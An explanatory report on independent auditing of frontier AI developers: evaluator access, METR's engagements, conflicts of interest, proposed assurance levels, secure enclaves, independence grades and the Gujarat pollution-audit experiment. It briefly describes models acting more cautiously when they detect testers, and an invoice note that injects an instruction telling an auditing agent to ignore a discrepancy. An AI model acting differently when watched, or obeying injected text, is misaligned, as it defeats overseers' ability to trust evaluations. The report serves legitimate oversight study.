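Evaluators' access to models has improved more clearly than the time they get for testing. In January, Brundage and colleagues reported that evaluators rarely if ever saw chains of thought, training data or model internals, and placed the best existing practice at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels. METR has since read chains of thought in several engagements. Less visible problems may persist. A developer may, without telling the evaluator, switch to a weaker version of the model when its servers are overloaded. Many developers also will not promise to keep test material out of later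 training, which could let later models do well on the tests from memory.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, deeper access than most private evaluators received. The British institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The institutes' public budgets do not depend on developers' goodwill, but in January their access still did. Governments publish little about their tests, although the British institute publishes more than most.

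Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people in total worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Money for hiring has since grown, at least at METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Finding the right people may be harder than raising money. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. By that standard, a team of three or six could audit only part of a frontier developer.

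Developers' worries about leaks also have some basis, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of four competing companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### Evaluators inside the company

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The company argued that it cannot publish all safety-relevant material because some would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

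On November 5, METR published its first results under the new arrangement in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Amodei had said that Anthropic could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable, and METR was able to publish this one.

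Readers have much less chance to judge the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

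The new access let METR compare Anthropic's private risk report with the public one and find a difference that outsiders could not have noticed by testing the model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

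Critics of the arrangement worry more about evaluators' contact with staff than about their access to documents. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticize people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Evaluators cannot easily get that access without risking capture. Shorter placements and rotating teams might reduce the risk, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

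Working as an insider could also distort the test results. The nonprofit Transluce found that frontier models were slightly more cautious when they inferred that the user worked for an AI company. An evaluator using a staff account may therefore see more cautious behavior than an ordinary user would.

Anthropic's older terms remained in use for a while. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the same report for METR, they saw only the company's internal version of it, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. It made no redactions. METR's engagements in 2026 show no steady progress in publication rights:

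| Engagement | Main access | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February–March | Internal models, chains of thought, non-public information | Could redact or withdraw, but not veto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, published June | API, chains of thought, written answers | Had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face incident, July–August | Six days on site, more than 1,000 transcripts | Could redact |
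| Claude Opus 5.5, published September | Ten business days of API access | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment review, published October | Internal risk report | Could veto or redact |
| Research speed at Anthropic, published November | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact |

### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its income comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But Brundage and colleagues write that the field generally relies on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers.

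Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs companies to invite it back. It cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's agreement, and the developer can choose another evaluator or none at all.

During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate later incidents. METR says this concern affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing the report and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its main conclusions. The concern is partly public-spirited, because the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting investigators. An evaluator can therefore sincerely believe that a milder report serves safety, which makes the pressure harder to resist than a bribe.

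There is some evidence that outside testers can criticize a company without ending the relationship. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. It said that a staff survey provided little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published its reviews of both the original and the planned revision. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But METR had accepted that the model was safe enough, and a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would strain the relationship far more.

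METR also accepts free computing credits. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, which is less than 1 percent of the $71 million it raised this year. But that figure covers only one project, and METR also uses free credits for its general research and engineering. OpenAI also let the team send queries at an unusually high rate, which METR might not have been able to buy. Credits limited to the evaluation would create less dependence than credits for general use.

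### Equity, staff moves and effective altruism

Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company. This rule goes further than the compromise described earlier, in which only lead auditors would have to give up their shares. Friendships, marriages and career plans are harder to regulate than shares, which an evaluator can sell or disclose.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, a September 2026 Axios article (Curi, 2026), reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been interested in catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher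 who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

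The critics combine two concerns that would probably bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Someone with a spouse or former colleagues at a company may be too lenient with it, while someone who joined the field out of fear of an AI catastrophe is more likely to exaggerate the danger. METR's reply about funding addresses neither concern. Its reply about timing is relevant to the first, but people often discuss a board seat before they take it, and the appointment date does not show when those discussions began.

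Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between the industry and audit roles. That would help, but it would keep some qualified people out of a very small field. As a less restrictive first step, evaluators could keep former employees off any assessment of the company they have just left. METR already commits to disclosing conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

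### Whether companies act on the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 separate findings and classified 211 as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might reveal a credible hazard under the developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

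The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 percent. Governments did not do much better. The study documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

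Companies did not necessarily ignore the 86 percent of serious problems counted as having no response. That count would include any fault that a developer fixed without announcing the repair, or announced as fixed without crediting the evaluator. Companies may have good reason to keep quiet about some security repairs. The sample also mixes invited tests with outside research, and it leaves out problems that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before anyone published. Much of the benefit of invited testing may come from these private reports and fixes.

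Even so, the public cannot rely on repairs that nobody can see. A duty to reply publicly to an evaluator's recommendations, like the one large online platforms have in the EU, would not force AI developers to fix anything, but it would show whether they had quietly fixed a problem or refused to. The Belfer Center study goes further and recommends formal procedures for verification and follow-up, modeled on those in industries such as drugs and transportation.

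### Shared standards and the European code

When every evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can choose the one that asks for the least. In December 2025 eight organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards and issued a first statement, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues list METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND among the founders, but not Apollo Research. A common standard makes it easier for a member to refuse poor terms, since the other members have reason to refuse them too. It does not constrain a developer that hires a non-member, and Accenture was not among the founders.

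Developers are writing their own guidance. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, to be used "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with the developer. OpenAI hopes that *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) will influence emerging standards for testing. Developers know a great deal about how tests go wrong, so their advice on methods is useful. They are less suited to writing rules about access and publication, where their interests conflict with the evaluator's.

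In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions whether the field is ready for auditing. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, a standard can guarantee an evaluator's access and independence long before it can specify what counts as a pass. The lack of an agreed test is also an argument against heavy redaction, because without one, readers need to see the evidence as well as the verdict.

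The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign it must undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. As of January 2026, many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

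The duty applies only as far as a signatory can find qualified evaluators. Some exception is reasonable because there are only a few hundred specialists in the world, and a strict duty might lead to hurried tests by people who do not understand the model. But the developer's terms affect whether it finds anyone. If it offers ten days of API access and insists on a veto, good evaluators may decline, and the developer could then cite their refusal as evidence of a shortage. A regulator would need to see what the developer had offered, and to whom, before accepting its claim of a shortage.

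## A proposed scale of assurance for frontier AI audits

An evaluator who tests a model for ten days can truthfully report finding nothing wrong, but a customer or a politician may mistake this for proof that the model is safe. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed grading every frontier audit by the strength of its evidence, so that readers would know how far to trust its conclusion.

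### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose an evaluator sends a chatbot 300 independent requests for help with a crime, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^300. That chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/300, or 1 percent. The evaluator can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. A 1 percent rate would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

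The calculation assumes that each test adds new information. If the 300 requests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 tests and the limit rises to 10 percent.

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Criminals can keep rephrasing a request until something works, so their requests are not random. Models may also treat a tester differently from an ordinary user, as Transluce found. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' reasoning sometimes showed they had recognized the person they were talking to, but that this is no longer visible in newer models. Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt replies that sampling ordinary conversations does not help anticipate new problems.

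To fix this, an auditor needs evidence beyond additional queries, such as the company's records, internal test results and staff interviews.

### The four levels

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers, which, as Fortune (2026) put it, should not "grade their own homework". Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become an auditor. According to The Decoder, AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. METR, by contrast, refuses donations from frontier developers' employees. AVERI's funding matters less while it mainly writes proposals than it would if the pilots grew into regular audits.

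Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in their paper published the same month. Several of its authors work for organizations that test or certify AI systems, so they have experience with auditing and also stand to benefit from more of it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
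| Access | API, chains of thought, ability to switch off filters, some internal information | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across departments | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Full access for several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
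| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampered hardware | Entirely new ways of cheating, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
| Who pays | No rule against the auditee | No rule against the auditee, but the auditor needs other sources of revenue | Someone other than the auditee | No separate rule |
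| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, within the past year, it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

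The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor checks a sample of the company's work and assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, whereas an AAL-3 auditor investigates whether it is. The ban on payment by the auditee also starts at AAL-3, which makes sense because an auditor paid by the company would have the most to lose by finding fraud. In the Indian trial, auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them, which supports the ban, though the trial concerned factories. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

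The higher levels also cover more of the company. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help someone who splits the request across several. A company can guard its public API well but protect the model's weights poorly, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the safeguards. An auditor who examined only the chatbot would miss both problems.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive audit scope in the existing literature but points out that no proposal, including this one, would audit what the people involved understand. This omission becomes more serious as AI systems do more of the research, since employees may approve work they could not explain to an auditor.

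### Two sample conclusions

Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an auditor might conclude at each level. At AAL-1, after three weeks with API access, the auditor reports that it "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At AAL-2, the auditor has "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure for the deployment.

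The AAL-1 statement depends on how hard the auditor looked, since a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have found evidence. The words "reliably" and "novel" narrow it further, because a system that sometimes helps with well-known attacks would still pass. The AAL-2 statement describes work the auditor did, which another auditor with the same access could repeat.

But the AAL-2 conclusion does not directly address whether the model is dangerous. A company could run poor tests, fully follow a lax release procedure, and still receive this report. Readers need to know what the procedure requires as well as how confident the auditor is that the company followed it.

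### How much access is enough

Each higher AAL combines deeper access with more time and resources. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether one of these can replace another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's depth of access to the model, number of queries, and size.

The first task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups, used 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The second task was to detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked, and access to the model's internal calculations was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four large language models, and the shallowest level of access to the models' internals brought most of the benefit.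 For kinds of lies the auditors had not trained on, deeper access did not always help, but a larger network did.

The first two tasks used toy models, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. But they suggest that a company and an auditor could sometimes settle a dispute about access by agreeing on more queries in place of the disputed access. This would be a poor trade when the auditor suspects the company of faking its answers, because the company could fake the additional answers too.

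### Keeping both sides' secrets

Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors work on the company's premises. Auditors can also use devices that the company monitors. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential documents and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would be an unfair advantage. A company can also divide its most sensitive information among several auditors so that no one person has all of it.

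Auditors have secrets too. A company that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then becomes worthless. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can hide the model from the auditor and the questions from the company:

1. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the cloud provider that owns the machine cannot read it.
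2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that this is the software it agreed to.
3. The company sends in its model and the auditor sends in the test questions.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The trial involved no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology data set stood in for the institute's questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. Preparing and approving the code took most of the rest.

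The first test in which both sides had real secrets took place in November 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on questions that no model had ever processed. The questions covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions.

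The protection had gaps. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though some of the code that ran the model was proprietary and it could not inspect all of it. Google's own services also verified the chip's signature. An enclave normally keeps data safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. The setup therefore seems to have protected AVERI's questions well against an accidental leak but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to see them. A cloud run by someone else would reduce that problem. The test also used only one chip, whereas the largest models would need many linked chips.

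The enclave let AVERI keep its questions secret but did not give it deeper access to the model, so AVERI still judged the model by its answers. The records and interviews that AAL-2 requires will mostly need people on the premises. NIST, the US standards institute, is working with OpenMined on confidential testing methods that could inform voluntary standards.

### When findings expire

A developer can change a filter, give a model a new tool or route some users to a different model without announcing a new release. Any of these changes could make a correct audit report misleading within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of them changes significantly, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviews the change.

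Auditors would time their checks to how fast things change. They would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release or a serious incident as they happen, and monitor the API's behavior continuously and automatically.

It is difficult to decide which changes should cancel a certificate. A frontier developer will hardly ever hold a valid one if every adjustment cancels it, but if only a new model does, the company can weaken its filters and keep the certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold yet.

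Someone also has to notice the change. An AAL-1 auditor has left by then and depends on the company to report it. An AAL-2 auditor is supposed to check that the public is using the model the auditor examined. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing enclave test results in a public registry so that users could verify that they are using an audited model. Until such methods are widely used, a fixed expiry date seems safer for AAL-1 reports than a promise to announce changes.

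### Who audits the auditors

Accounting scandals at Enron and other companies led the United States to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious violations. A government would give final approval to its standards. They suggest varying the nonprofit's funding, giving several governments power over board appointments, and choosing many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for any one interest to control it.

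One of its methods could be a back-check, in which a second auditor repeats an audit with the same access. This would raise the chance of exposing a false clean report, and the earlier calculation showed that raising that chance can make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. Back-checks would be expensive in a field with so few qualified people, but repeating a random sample of the work might be enough to deter most auditors from cutting corners.

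The body would need legislation, which may take years. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and donors to fund public reports on audit quality, published at least quarterly. The reports, which could embarrass a careless auditor but not disqualify one, would include how often auditors agree when they see the same evidence.

Stricter oversight could also deter auditors. Audit firms are far smaller than frontier developers, and a firm that fears being sued over an honest report may refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as this protection does not leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability for the same harm.

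### Whether low levels lend false comfort

AAL-1 will probably mislead some readers. A company could advertise that it has "achieved AI Assurance Level 1", which sounds like passing a test, but the level only describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues say that an engagement at this level would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it is better evidence than a company's own assessment.

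*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-point scale that is harder to misuse. The lowest rating means the auditor did not get enough access to do the evaluation, and the next means access was adequate but the system fell short of basic industry expectations. If the auditor gets inadequate access at any stage of the system's development or use, the whole system receives the lowest rating, so a company cannot improve its rating by hiding something. The AALs do not work this way, although Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

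The AALs have the advantage of separating the auditor's confidence from the verdict. An audit report could combine the two ideas by printing the verdict next to the level and a list of what an audit at that level cannot detect. If a company then quoted only the level, readers could easily look up what it had left out.

Better grades also do not ensure that anyone acts on a finding. In November 2026, Miranda Bogen argued that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

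### Whether the readiness dates have held

AAL-2 was due by mid-2026, provided the field invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's pilot at four companies came closest to that level in that period, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls it the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. But the assessment window lasted four weeks, whereas an AAL-2 audit takes months. The pilot also focused on rogue AI agents, while Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

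METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was narrower still. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. The team METR placed at Anthropic in the fall has access closer to AAL-2, but its first reports covered particular risks rather than the whole company.

Standard methods are not ready either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI audits, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor.

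Parts of AAL-2 exist, but an audit of a whole company is behind schedule. AAL-3 by early 2027 now looks very unlikely, though Brundage and colleagues called that date uncertain and said it depended on large investments starting soon.

### Whether companies can afford it

A million dollars, or even several million a year, is a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could be a serious burden for a small developer whose model is nearly as capable.

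The cost estimates, which Brundage and colleagues describe as loose and very uncertain, may also be too low. METR used $400,000 in free computing credits in six days at OpenAI, an amount within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor who refused free credits would have to bill someone for the computing.

A shortage of specialists is likely to limit audits before a shortage of money does. As an invented example, if an AAL-2 audit takes 20 specialists six months and ten companies need one every year, the audits would require 100 person-years of specialist work annually. The field had only a few hundred full-time evaluators in January. AAL-3 would require many more specialists, because several accredited auditors would work at each company for years.

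Auditors can save labor by using AI. METR's team at OpenAI had to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens (small chunks of text) long, and gave much of the reading to AI agents. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the investigators could not be sure that their AI was accurately reporting what the other AI had done.

### Grading independence

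Another proposal addresses that doubt. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that an audit of an AI agent can fail to be independent in three ways, and they grade each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared AI components | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
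| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the AI provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organization that the auditee pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that an outside witness can show to be unaltered |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI model, or checks by fixed rules | Records produced inside protected hardware |

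An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit therefore gets a 0 if the auditor relies on the audited company's own model to do the checking, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If a company will not disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1.

Shared components matter because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the company's AI and the auditor's AI each miss 10 percent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1 percent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the figure becomes

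p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is 0.1. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, at which both systems miss nearly 5 percent of faults. Buying the auditor's model from a different vendor therefore helps less than one might expect, which is why the top grade calls for checks that do not depend on a similar model.

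They apply the grades to an imaginary AI agent that checks invoices. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, telling the agent to ignore a discrepancy. If the company's internal auditors use a second agent from the same model family, the note will probably fool that one too, and the audit gets a 0. An audit by an outside firm that uses another vendor's model, a rule-based invoice check and protected records gets a 2. It would get a 3 if the company being audited weren't paying the firm.

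In their mathematical model, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family reports, in the worst case, 8.9 percent of the faults that the company's agent missed, while an internal team with a different model and protected records reports 51.6 percent. These figures depend on assumptions, including that an internal team reports 60 percent of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the internal team would still report more of the missed faults unless it reported fewer than about one in ten of those it found. Nobody has yet measured any of these rates in real audits.

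The single grade also hides large differences between audits. In the model, the worst-case share of faults caught and reported ranges from zero to 51.6 percent among audits with a grade of 1, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. Even three high grades would not make a badly chosen question useful or reveal records the auditor never received.

METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably score no higher than 1 on this scale, even though METR accepts no fees from AI companies. Its evidence came from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and its AI agents apparently ran on OpenAI's own models, since the team had to ask OpenAI for higher usage limits. Investigators can overcome their reliance on a company's models by repeating the most important checks by hand. But METR could have verified the transcripts only if OpenAI had kept tamper-evident records from before the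 incident.

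## The Gujarat experiment: auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund

Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for independence only when a third party appoints and pays the auditor. The best evidence that this makes auditors more honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator tested this arrangement on factory audits in 2009 and 2010. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the effects on the audits and on pollution.

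### The old system

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to have an annual audit, because government inspections had failed to enforce the legal limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor made three visits a year, each lasting about a day, and measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler chimney. The report went to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

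Gujarat's audit system already had accreditation, rotation and heavy penalties, which reformers often recommend for AI audits. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report, and plants that filed no report could lose their water and electricity.

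Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and the average price was about 24,000. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the same experiment, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

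The regulator hardly used the audit reports because it did not trust them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator was not following up on them, but lost the case. Industry representatives had also sought several extensions, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers listed 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that seemed to need an audit. They assigned half at random to a new system and then dropped plants from both groups that turned out to be exempt. That left 233 plants in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

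1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
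4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated this figure for each pollutant:

(audit reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts pollutants with different units on one scale. The researchers averaged the figures for water and for air separately, then averaged the two results. A negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

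Each part of the new system changes a term in the earlier inequality, in which honest reporting is more profitable for the auditor if p × L > q × F. Random assignment brings q close to zero, since an unhappy plant cannot choose a different auditor next year. Because the central fund pays the auditor, the plant no longer controls F. Back-checks raise p, the chance that someone exposes a false report. Pay for accuracy raises L, the auditor's loss from being exposed, by up to 17,500 rupees per audit.

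### What the auditors reported

Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The difference was easiest to see in the readings for particulates (soot and dust), which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. The table gives the share of readings that fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

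| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the back-check readings did not. This is strong evidence that auditors were making up figures, because if plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than measuring a very low reading.

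Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, and reduced the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. A stricter comparison of the same firms, which also adjusted for back-checked pollution levels, found a difference in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.12).

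### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

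The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off more than 70 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent when readings were under one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit could therefore be reported accurately and keep polluting at the same level with little risk of either penalty.

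A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarged the estimated effect. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real because those plants had a record of violations.

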